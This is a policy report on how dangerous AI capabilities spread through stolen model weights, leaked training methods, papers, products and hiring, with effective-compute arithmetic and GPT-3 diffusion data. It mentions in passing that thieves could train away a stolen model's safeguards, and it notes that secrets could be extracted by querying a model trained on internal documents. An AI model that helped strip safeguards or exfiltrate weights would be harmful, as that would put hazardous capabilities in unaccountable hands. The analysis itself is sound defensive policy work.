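# Leaked Training Methods and Stolen Model Weights as Routes by Which Dangerous AI Capabilities Spread

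## Model weights, training methods and the choice between protecting them

A company that develops advanced artificial intelligence has two assets that a rival firm, a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service might want: the trained model, which is a computer file, and the knowledge of how to train such models, which is partly in code and documents and partly in the heads of its staff. If the model can do something dangerous, such as help an unskilled person make a biological weapon, others can gain that ability in two main ways. They can obtain the file and run it, or they can learn the methods and build a comparable model. Protecting either asset costs money and tries the patience of researchers, who work more slowly when they may not read each other's code or take a laptop home. Both the money and the patience are limited, so the company must divide them between protecting the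 file and protecting the knowledge.

A developer need not protect its model weights and its training methods equally. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) give the example of a developer that defends its model against the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, but its methods only against opportunistic professional hackers. Such a developer judges the model to be the more likely target. A published safety policy may not reveal this kind of judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which promises tighter security for the model and its code, and limits on which staff can access the training environments. The evaluators gave the policy no credit for measurable containment thresholds because it has none, and a reader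 cannot tell from the quoted promises how far the developer intends to take either measure.

Guidance on protecting training methods is also less developed than guidance on protecting model weights. RAND published its framework for protecting models in 2024 but did not publish one for methods until July 2026. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on how attackers might tamper with AI systems, calls the field of securing algorithmic secrets "significantly underdeveloped".

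### How a developer makes a model

The three inputs to a modern AI model are compute, data and algorithms. Compute means specialised chips and the calculations they perform. A model's training compute is the number of calculations used to train it. Researchers count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes model development in stages. Developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. They then pre-train the model, which at this point is a network of simple processing units in layers. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength. The developers run billions or trillions of examples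 through the network, and whenever the model makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts those numbers to improve the model's performance. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but still needs refining.

In post-training, engineers refine the base model by training it further on selected examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This stage needs less compute than pre-training but much more labour. Finally, engineers connect the model to other software to make a product. This software includes scaffolding, which is the set of programs that give the model tools and memory and let it plan and retry tasks. According to Bengio and colleagues, building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

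Training produces a set of adjusted numbers, the model weights, and anyone with the file that holds them can run the model on suitable chips. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who co-wrote both RAND frameworks, describes the weights as the culmination of everything costly in training. A thief might still need details of the model's architecture and some skill in machine learning, but Nevo considers these minor compared with the cost of producing the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding models from intruders while they run on shared hardware, similarly says that the weights hold the developer's investment in "a compact, executable form". The same file often contains the model's safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that an adversary who obtains the weights could remove the restrictions the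 developer trained into them and redistribute the unrestricted model.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

Training methods are harder to define than model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insight" for a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or some similar quality. Other writers say "algorithmic secret", and this section uses "method" for both. The definition covers ideas and working code, including new ways of cleaning data, but excludes the weights, the chips and the raw data. It also excludes common knowledge in the field, such as backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust the weights, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation. The notes from RAND's expert workshop add knowledge of what does not work,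 which a recipient (anyone who ends up with the method, lawfully or not) can use to skip experiments that would have failed.

RAND sorts insights into three classes by the point at which the developer applies them:

- Pretraining and training-time insights change how a developer builds the base model. An example is the finding that, with a fixed amount of compute, a developer often does better to train a smaller model on more data than a larger model on less.
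- Post-training insights improve a base model afterwards, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer.
- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or more capable in use ("inference" is the running of a trained model). In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the text and the large model only checks it.

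The classes overlap. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, appears in RAND's lists both as a training strategy and as a way to cut running costs, and scaffolding appears under both post-training and inference. The classes are a useful checklist of places to look for sensitive knowledge but a poor basis for choosing security controls. RAND declines to match particular controls to particular classes because the same insight usually exists in several forms at once. A training recipe may be code in a repository, a page of internal documentation and something its developers remember, so a thief can copy the code, steal the page or get a developer to talk.

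A common measure of what methods contribute is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by how efficiently the methods turn it into capability. If a new technique halves the calculations needed to reach some level of performance, the developer's effective compute doubles with no extra chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is one and a half halvings a year, or a yearly gain of a little under threefold. Training compute for leading models was also growing about fivefold a year, so effective compute grew roughly fifteenfold a year. These are averages over the progress of a whole field, much of which researchers published openly. They show that methods together matter a great deal, but not how much any single secret contributes.

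### Why some insights leak more easily than others

RAND identifies four properties that determine how exposed an insight is, the most obvious being its complexity and size. A new prompt format or tuning trick may take only a few sentences to explain, so one employee can memorise it. A custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much for anyone to memorise.

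The number of people with access matters as much. Nevo's calculation about weights also applies to methods. If a company gives 50 employees full access and is 98% confident that each of them won't leak, the chance that none does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third, assuming they decide independently. With 100 employees the chance drops to about 13%, and with ten it is about 82%. The 98% is illustrative (Nevo doubts that any chief executive could honestly claim so much for 50 people), and colleagues do not in fact decide independently. Still, the risk of a leak clearly rises with the number of people who have access, and this is a bigger problem for methods. A company can allow only a handful of people to copy the weights, since most staff only need to use the model, but researchers and engineers have to know a training technique to apply it.

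How an insight can be stolen depends on what form it takes and where it is kept. It may exist in source code, design documents, slides for management or the weights themselves. Some of it may be tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. A competitor who hires the right engineer may get mostly tacit knowledge, which a hacker would miss even after copying every file on a server.

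Observability is the extent to which outsiders can detect an insight from the product. Benchmark results, response times and outputs can reveal something about a model's architecture. The idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem in explicit steps before they answer, was easy to notice and reverse-engineer once such models were on sale. A subtle training trick, however, may leave no visible trace. Internal security cannot protect an insight that any customer can infer, so the developer's only real choice is whether and when to release the product.

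Two further properties affect how much an outsider would want the insight. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before a better method replaces it or another group discovers it independently. RAND estimates that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years. Shelf life should weigh heavily in security budgets, because it makes little sense to spend a lot protecting a method that competitors will soon discover themselves.

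Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how much information it takes to convey. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most current models, which is compact enough for an eavesdropper to pick up from one phone call. The example is good, but it is a single case, and the transformer's inventors published their design, so nobody knows how long it would have stayed secret. The wider analysis draws on a literature scan and the judgement of 20 experts. Most of them are security specialists and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, so their view of how information escapes deserves more confidence than their view of which information matters.

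### A file on a few servers and an idea in a conversation

These properties make weights easier to protect than methods. Starting at the second of its five levels, RAND's framework for weights requires developers to store them only on servers, never on laptops or other local devices. This rule alone prevents whole categories of attack. No comparable rule would work for methods, because researchers have to read, discuss and try them. The workshop notes describe insights that one person could pass to another in a 30-minute call.

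RAND illustrates the difficulty with an invented company. A researcher who selects training data needs to know how a colleague's training recipe depends on the data, and she asks him over the company's chat service. He pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. Neither has acted in bad faith, but an intruder who compromised any one of those employees' accounts, or the laptop, would now obtain a method worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved compute. RAND's central remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that no person or system holds more of it than the work requires. The colleague would then have sent only a summary of how the recipe responds to different data.

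The two assets also overlap, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques used to train the model. RAND therefore treats suitable protection of the weights as a precondition for protecting methods, and adds further measures on top. A developer can sensibly guard its weights more heavily than its methods, but the reverse makes much less sense.

### Routes that need no theft

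Keeping model weights and training methods secret would not stop all spread. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Closed-weight models stay on the developer's machines, and customers send them requests. Even with a closed-weight model, a customer can attempt distillation by collecting the model's answers and training a "student" model to imitate them. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing "teacher" model, so it cannot by itself advance the best models, but it can bring others closer to them.

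Post-training and scaffolding are applied to a model that already exists, and both cost much less than pre-training. A small team that learns a good technique of either kind can use it on an open-weight model without paying for a large training run. RAND suggests that such insights may deserve particular attention for this reason.

### What makes a capability dangerous

A capability is dangerous here if it could materially help someone cause large-scale harm. Biology and cybersecurity are the usual examples, and in both the same skill serves defenders and attackers. In September 2026 the developer Anthropic released one model in two forms. The *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in those two fields, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Because both forms share the same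 underlying model, both have the ability, and the safeguards govern who may use it.

Most algorithmic insights are not specifically dangerous. Speculative decoding makes a chatbot cheaper to run, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data improves both poetry and program code. A few insights are specific to a hazardous field, and a developer can assess those by the harm they would make easier. For the rest, RAND says it is "highly contested" whether wide diffusion does society more good than harm.

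General training methods can produce a specific dangerous capability. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, could find weaknesses in software and combine them into complete attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this ability as a primary reason Anthropic decided against a general release. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. A security officer who searched the project's documents for dangerous methods might therefore have found only techniques for improving the model's programming.

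## What a recipient gains from stolen weights and from a stolen method

Someone who steals a leading model's weights can use the model as soon as they find servers to run it, while someone who steals a training method must first train a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call weights "immediate, deployable capability" and a method a "generative advantage", because the recipient can apply the method to one model after another and adapt it to their own machines. They therefore consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model.

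One example of a method worth stealing is reinforcement learning from human feedback. An adversary who had obtained the core techniques before researchers published them would have had no model to run, but could have greatly improved every language model it trained from then on. A recipient without the compute, data and engineers to apply a method can do little with it except sell it to someone who has them. These requirements are easy to underestimate. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model, which excludes earlier research and trial runs. Analysts cited by RAND put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

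A recipient needs much less to use stolen weights than to use a stolen method, but gets only the model as it stood on the day of the theft and must steal again to get the next one. In the informal essay *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a thief could earn much from them. The developer has more servers and lower costs, so it would undercut anyone who sold access to a copy, and a buyer would pay little if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind. But a thief could train away the model's refusals, and a model that could help someone plan a biological attack on the day of the theft could still do so years later, even after it had become commercially worthless.

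### How much time a method saves

Effective compute (E) puts a rough number on the value of a method:

E = A × C

where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods. If the methods that everyone knows have an A of 1, a secret method that cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third has an A of 3.

The advantage wears off as other people's methods improve. Suppose the secret multiplies efficiency by m, while the efficiency of the whole field grows g-fold each year. After t years the field has improved by gᵗ (g to the power of t), and it has caught up with the secret when gᵗ = m. Solving for t gives the time saved:

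t = ln(m) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a threefold method (m = 3) in a field whose efficiency triples every year, t is exactly one year. At g = 6 it is about seven months, and at g = 16 about five. The faster the field moves, the less time any one secret saves.

This calculation holds only under generous assumptions: the method gives the same multiple at every scale of training, the recipient uses it at once, the field improves at a steady rate, and its improvements reach the recipient as they appear. It also assumes that the recipient's compute stays constant. If that compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for the leading developers, effective compute grows 15-fold a year at g = 3, and a threefold method is worth less than five months.

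It is also doubtful that the recipient would get the full benefit of the method on top of whatever they already use. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the gains from a series of well-known improvements, first separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combination gave only 7.9-fold. A technique that tripled the efficiency of the developer's old recipe might therefore add much less to a thief's recipe that is already good.

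### How fast the field improves without a theft

Researchers disagree widely about g. RAND cites a halving time of about eight months from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that this estimate was based on 231 models and was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is equivalent to just under threefold a year, with an interval from 1.8-fold to a little over sixfold. The figure covers only pre-training, and the data end in 2023, before reasoning models went on sale.

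Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) included later models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of ability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they estimated how much ability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. They based this estimate on three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had used one recipe at several sizes within each generation. They then attributed to better methods any improvement in the leading models that compute could not explain. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. Using the Llama 3.1 models alone gave 20-fold, while the two older generations gave fourfold and fivefold, and the team could not explain the difference.

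The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published an even higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, the analyst plotted the models that had reached it with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025, and measured how fast the compute needed fell. The median fall across all levels was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights chosen at the analyst's discretion, was about 60-fold. The analyst forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

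MIRI's numbers include post-training and measure catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has. This is close to what matters for the spread of a dangerous capability, but it is an awkward baseline for the value of a secret, because some of the measured progress could itself be the result of spread. A follower may need less compute partly because it used leaked methods or distilled a leader's model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because these models benefit from compute that isn't counted in their own training totals.

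Experiments give a much lower rate than any of these. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han trained small models using the public recipes and datasets of successive years from 2019 to 2025, and found that efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year. However, their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-millionth of what the largest developers use.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, compares estimates whose error bars stretch from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The essay, written by someone who also worked on the 2024 study, gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The 2024 study treated all developers as equally efficient at any given date, and a critic has argued that real growth could be up to nine times slower as a result. Developers also tune their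 models to the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Anyone who uses the formula should therefore try several values of g.

### When a threefold method changes the outcome

Suppose a dangerous capability appears in models trained by public methods with 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a secret method cuts the requirement to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These numbers are invented but plausible, since Bengio and colleagues think the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

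A developer with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP crosses the line only if it has the method. Without it, the developer needs 2.5 times as much compute and, at g = 3, would wait about ten months for public methods to close the gap. A developer with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP crosses the line either way, so the method only saves it money. A small group with 10²⁴ FLOP needs 1,500 times as much compute without the method and 500 times as much with it. The leak therefore determines whether an organisation crosses the line only if that organisation has between 5 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and there can be only a few of those.

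With stolen weights, the small group would have the capability as soon as it could rent servers to run the model. Running a model takes far less compute than training it.

The small group can also wait. If it keeps the same compute and the field keeps improving, the requirement will eventually fall to 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows how long that would take for each estimate of g.

| Source of the estimate | g | Time the method saves | Wait with the method | Wait without it |
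|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57 | 2.4 years | 13.8 years | 16.2 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, rounded | 3 | 1 year | 5.7 years | 6.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 7 months | 3.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 6 months | 2.7 years | 3.2 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 5 months | 2.2 years | 2.6 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 3 months | 1.5 years | 1.8 years |

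Cheaper chips would shorten the wait further. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year over the long run. For a group with the method and a fixed budget, this would cut the wait at g = 3 from 5.7 years to about four.

At every value of g, the field's ordinary progress helps the small group far more than the leak does. *The Closing Window* (2026) projects that, if this trend continues, dangerous models would come within reach first of small computer clusters that no regulator monitors, and perhaps eventually of a single consumer graphics card. Keeping one threefold method secret would delay that by a few months or a couple of years.

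### Whether a method is worth as much to a small developer

The arithmetic so far has assumed that a method worth a threefold gain is worth that much to everyone. To test whether gains are the same at every scale, Gundlach and colleagues began with the rate in the 2024 study, which implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they swapped out a small transformer's modern components one by one, most were worth less than a factor of two, and all of them together less than ten. Adding other papers' estimates for innovations they had not tested brought the total to under 100, which left a gap of more than 200-fold.

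Their explanation is that some innovations help mainly at large scale. They trained transformers of various sizes alongside LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend continues up to the amounts of compute used for training in 2023, switching to transformers made training 352 times as efficient. Dividing compute better between model size and training data multiplied efficiency by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the progress the team could reconstruct. At the tiny scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate that all algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the gain from a decade of improvement in chips.

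If secret methods behave like this, a technique worth threefold to a leading laboratory could be worth much less to the group with 10²⁴ FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contains an extreme version of the idea. In the notation used above, it replaces E = A × C with

E = min(A, C) × C

where min(A, C) is the smaller of the two quantities. Better methods then help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. A developer whose C is already below A gains nothing from a further rise in A, however large, until it gets more chips.

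The experiments behind this were small, using transformers of at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude of compute, and they themselves acknowledge that LSTMs might have done better with more careful tuning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for scale-dependent gains in historical data and judged them negligible. The low rate of progress that Patel and Han found in small models fits the scale-dependent account, but it has other possible explanations, including their choice of easy tests.

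Some methods may favour small developers. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data raised efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better model recipes raised it only 3.7-fold. They suspect that the gain from data would shrink in larger models, because small models have limited capacity and benefit most from carefully selected data. If so, a leaked procedure for filtering data would be more useful to a start-up than a leaked architecture.

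Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, also found that private methods matter most below the frontier. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and separated the effect of training compute on test scores from the effects of release date and developer. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. This study and Gundlach's, which Thompson also worked on, seem to contradict each other, but they measured different things. Gundlach's team compared network designs and training procedures. The differences between developers in the later study also reflect their datasets and any larger "teacher" models they learned from, which a thief would not necessarily get by copying a developer's code.

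The later study is also least reliable for the developers and models that would most interest thieves. Its efficiency estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to distinguish those companies from small developers. For several large closed models, the team relied on outside guesses about training compute, although the main results held when they left those models out. The study also excludes reasoning models. Still, it suggests that a thief who takes a company's whole recipe could gain much more than threefold. But a 60-fold gain would still leave the group that has 10²⁴ FLOP short of the line by a factor of 25.

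### How wider access can coexist with a lasting lead

Falling compute requirements do not necessarily let followers overtake leaders. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget produces a better model, which helps everyone, including whoever has the largest budget.

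Pilz and colleagues describe how a capability spreads as training becomes more efficient. Large investors in compute reach it first, followed by companies with moderate budgets. Eventually individuals and academic groups can train a model that has it, but by then the large investors have better models. On this account, dangerous capabilities usually appear first in a handful of companies, which then have some time to warn governments and build defences before others catch up.

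Unlike ordinary progress, a leaked method makes followers more efficient without helping the leader, who already uses it. By saving the recipient time, the leak also leaves less time for others to prepare defences. How much this matters depends on the hazard. A developer with a better model might find and fix software flaws before criminals with a weaker model exploit them. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model may not find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker one helped to design. In that case the leader's advantage offers little protection, because the damage depends on the follower's absolute capabilities.

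They also note an exception to the rule that dangerous capabilities need a lot of compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth as much as the language model GPT-3 from the same period. A specialised biological model of that size would be well within reach of the small group in the example. Secrecy about methods and data may be the main barrier to building such models.

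### Five kinds of recipient

The table compares recipients in the more common case of a large general-purpose model and a secret pre-training method that gives about a threefold improvement. The entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Recipient | With stolen weights | With a stolen pre-training method |
|---|---|---|
| Lone person | Full use of the model, if they can rent suitable servers | Almost nothing, unless they find a buyer |
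| Criminal group | Full use without safeguards, for example in cyberattacks | Something to sell |
| Start-up | A model it could not safely offer to customers | Cheaper versions of the models it already trains |
| Rival laboratory | A brief gain, larger if the model is unreleased | Better results from every later training run |
| State | Immediate use in espionage, surveillance or weapons research | A large gain if its laboratories have nearly enough compute already |

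A start-up that stole a model could not safely sell it, because the original developer might recognise it. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to give a hidden response to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any suspicious product. A stolen method leaves less evidence, and a start-up may acquire one just by hiring somebody who knows it.

States vary the most in what they would gain. RAND argues that a country with stolen algorithms could offset a shortage of advanced chips, but a method that makes training three times as efficient can make up for a threefold shortage at best. A state whose best laboratory has a third of the compute it needs should therefore want the method, while one with a hundredth would still fall far short and should want the weights. A state could also use both, perhaps by giving stolen weights to its intelligence services while its laboratories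 worked on the methods.

The table would look different for post-training and scaffolding techniques, since even a lone person could use one on an open-weight model.

### What stolen weights reveal and what they can invent

A thief can probably work out few of the developer's methods from the weights alone. Banerjee thinks the file reveals the model's architecture but not much else. It contains the result of training but no record of how the developer chose the data or which experiments failed. The exception is a model that the developer has trained on its own internal documents, because a thief could extract the company's secrets by asking the model about them. A developer that builds such an assistant for its engineers should protect the weights both as a model and as a copy of its methods. Banerjee adds that an intruder skilled enough to steal the weights has probably taken many of the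 methods as well.

The distinction between stealing weights and stealing a method weakens further once a model can do AI research, because whoever steals the model can use it to find new methods. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes its developer's research five times as fast. A thief who ran the same model might speed up their own research about as much. At g = 3, making five years of progress in one year would multiply efficiency by 243 (3⁵), far more than any single stolen technique could.

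The real gain would probably be smaller, because researchers have to test ideas by training models, and a thief with few chips could run few tests. If the best new methods also work only at large scale, as in the min(A, C) formula, even a brilliant automated researcher would soon run out of improvements its owner could use. Epoch AI considers this argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky, and sees plausible ways for automated researchers to get around the shortage of compute. A lone thief would still be badly placed to benefit. A rival laboratory or a state with large computing resources could gain a great deal, and might reasonably prefer the weights of an unreleased research model to any method the developer has written down.

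## How methods spread through papers, products and hiring

A rival can often get a training method without stealing it. It may read the inventors' paper, work out the method from a product, or hire someone who knows it. All three routes are lawful, and defences against hackers do little to block them.

### What published papers have given away

Eight researchers at Google published the design of the transformer in 2017, and from then on anyone could build on it. OpenAI, a competitor, used it for its GPT series of language models.

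Reinforcement learning from human feedback became public in stages. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described the core technique in 2017, using it to train simulated robots and video game agents. In 2022 OpenAI explained in detail how it had used the technique to make GPT-3, its 2020 language model, follow instructions. The value of stealing the technique early, as in the example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, would have depended on the date. A thief in 2016 would have gained a lead of about a year, but no language model was then good enough to benefit much. By 2021 the idea was already public in the 2017 paper, so a theft would have added only the details of making it work on a large model and the knowledge that this was worth the effort.

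In March 2022, DeepMind published a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Ben Cottier estimates in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) that the rule cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 to about a third. Meta had finished training its own replica of GPT-3 about two months before DeepMind's publication, using an older method that required more compute.

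Not all disclosure is deliberate. The experts RAND consulted were particularly concerned about employees who reveal sensitive details in conference talks and casual conversation.

### How disclosure has narrowed

Developers were already delaying papers several years ago. Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by four months and that DeepMind delayed the paper on its Gopher model by nine. Both seem to have done so partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. In 2022 he was 70% confident that the leading developers would publish less in future, because they would want to protect their advantages and avoid regulators.

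The *Financial Times*, citing interviews with current and former researchers, reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made it harder to get papers approved. The company replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

A six-month delay in publication may remove much of a secret's value. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 or the research behind it, another developer would have made the same discovery in about six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. If that is typical, a paper published after a six-month delay often describes something competitors have just discovered or are about to. A shorter embargo would help competitors more, and a longer one would deny the researchers credit for little gain in secrecy. But some methods leave fewer clues than GPT-3 did,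 and competitors might take years to discover them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly survey of what developers disclose, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they reveal the size of their training data. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. These averages are not directly comparable, because the 2025 edition has new indicators and includes companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

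Comparing the same companies across years helps a little. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Mistral's score may have fallen partly because it did not submit a report in 2025. The researchers had to gather the information themselves, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. Meta and OpenAI did submit reports, so this cannot explain their falls, though the new indicators might. The clearest evidence of growing secrecy is individual disclosures that companies stopped making. For example, AI21 Labs stated in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its model, but gave no figure in 2025.

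The index is a weak measure of how far companies have stopped disclosing their methods. Only three of its 100 indicators directly concern methods, covering whether the developer discloses the stages of training, the objective of each stage and the code. Three more concern data processing. A company's total score depends much more on matters such as usage policies and water consumption. Still, Wan and colleagues found companies especially secretive about training data and training compute, which a competitor would need to know to reproduce a model. Companies that publish a model's weights do not necessarily disclose how they trained it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of their main models but averaged only 30 points.

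### What a released product reveals

A competitor can learn from a product that a result is possible, and sometimes how to achieve it. Knowing that it is possible matters most to a developer that already has the chips and engineers. Such a developer may have considered the idea and decided it was not worth tens of millions of dollars, but the decision to spend that money is much easier once someone else's product works.

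GPT-3 is the best-studied example. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers, sold access to the model and published a paper about it. According to an account quoted in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022), another part of the same study, OpenAI protected the weights because they were expensive to recreate, and assumed the paper contained no truly new insight. Some researchers thought the paper was the more dangerous release, because it showed that a developer could get impressive capabilities simply by using far more compute and data.

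According to Cottier, Google and DeepMind could already have collected the data and trained a model like GPT-3, but they did not know how useful it would be or how predictably performance would improve with scale. Excitement about GPT-3 grew most sharply some time after the paper appeared, when people with access to the model began posting examples of what it could do, so the product seems to have persuaded people whom the paper had not.

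The idea of reasoning models also spread quickly, although OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its first such model from customers. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes in the essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that DeepSeek published a similar approach a few months later.

Even an unreleased model is difficult to keep secret for long. DeepMind kept Gopher secret for about a year, but a journalist appears to have described OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or early work on it, 11 months before the company announced it. Cottier suspects that news of unreleased models also passes between researchers at different laboratories.

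### How GPT-3's methods reached other developers

Cottier studied nine language models in detail, seven of which he classed as "GPT-3-like". To qualify, a model had to have a dense design (one that uses all its parameters for every word), learn by predicting text, and use at least 10²³ FLOP in training. Over about 500 hours of research, most of it between April and August 2022, he collected public information and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had experience developing large language models.

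He looked for four ways in which a developer could obtain such a model or the means to make one:

- open publication, when the original developer releases it;
- replication, when another developer trains a model of identical design from scratch and gets within 2% of the original's performance;
- incremental research, when a developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result;
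- multiple discovery, when two developers have the same idea independently.

DeepMind was the first to surpass GPT-3. It produced Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not publish until December 2021. During that year, outsiders would have greatly overestimated OpenAI's lead. The first successful replication, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. Meta released it in May 2022 and let approved researchers download the weights. Its accuracy was about 2% lower than GPT-3's on average across 14 tests. By then, incremental research had produced nine other GPT-3-like models, and none of their developers had made the weights widely available.

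Compute was the main obstacle to building GPT-3-like models. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, a sevenfold fall that came largely from better chips. The totals were $49 million and $6 million including experiments and failed attempts. Expertise was the next obstacle, while data and algorithmic insights held developers back much less because data was comparatively cheap and most of the insights were public. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, small company, independent group or state laboratory had built a publicly known GPT-3-like model on its own.

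Three things helped other developers build models like GPT-3. The most important was publicity about what GPT-3 could do. The second was sponsorship. The cloud company CoreWeave gave free compute to EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that was trying to replicate GPT-3, and French research agencies gave €3 million to train a model called BLOOM. The third was free software. OpenAI had not published the tools it used to train GPT-3 on large numbers of chips, but the chip company Nvidia released its own, called Megatron-LM, which both Meta and EleutherAI used. Cottier calls this kind of process a "diffusion cascade", in which the spread of related tools, data and smaller models makes it easier to reproduce a model that its developer has kept closed.

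His estimates also allow a rough comparison between knowing that a result is possible and having the method for achieving it. The hyperparameters in the table are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how much the model's weights change after each mistake.

| Information | Developer | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that GPT-3 existed | DeepMind and Google | 6 months sooner | 1 to 18 months |
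| GPT-3's published hyperparameters | EleutherAI | 1 month sooner | 0 to 3 months |
| Lack of open training code | EleutherAI | 2 months later | 1 to 6 months |
| Lack of open training code | Meta | 2 weeks later | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Lack of large datasets and code to prepare them | EleutherAI | 4 weeks later | 1 to 10 weeks |

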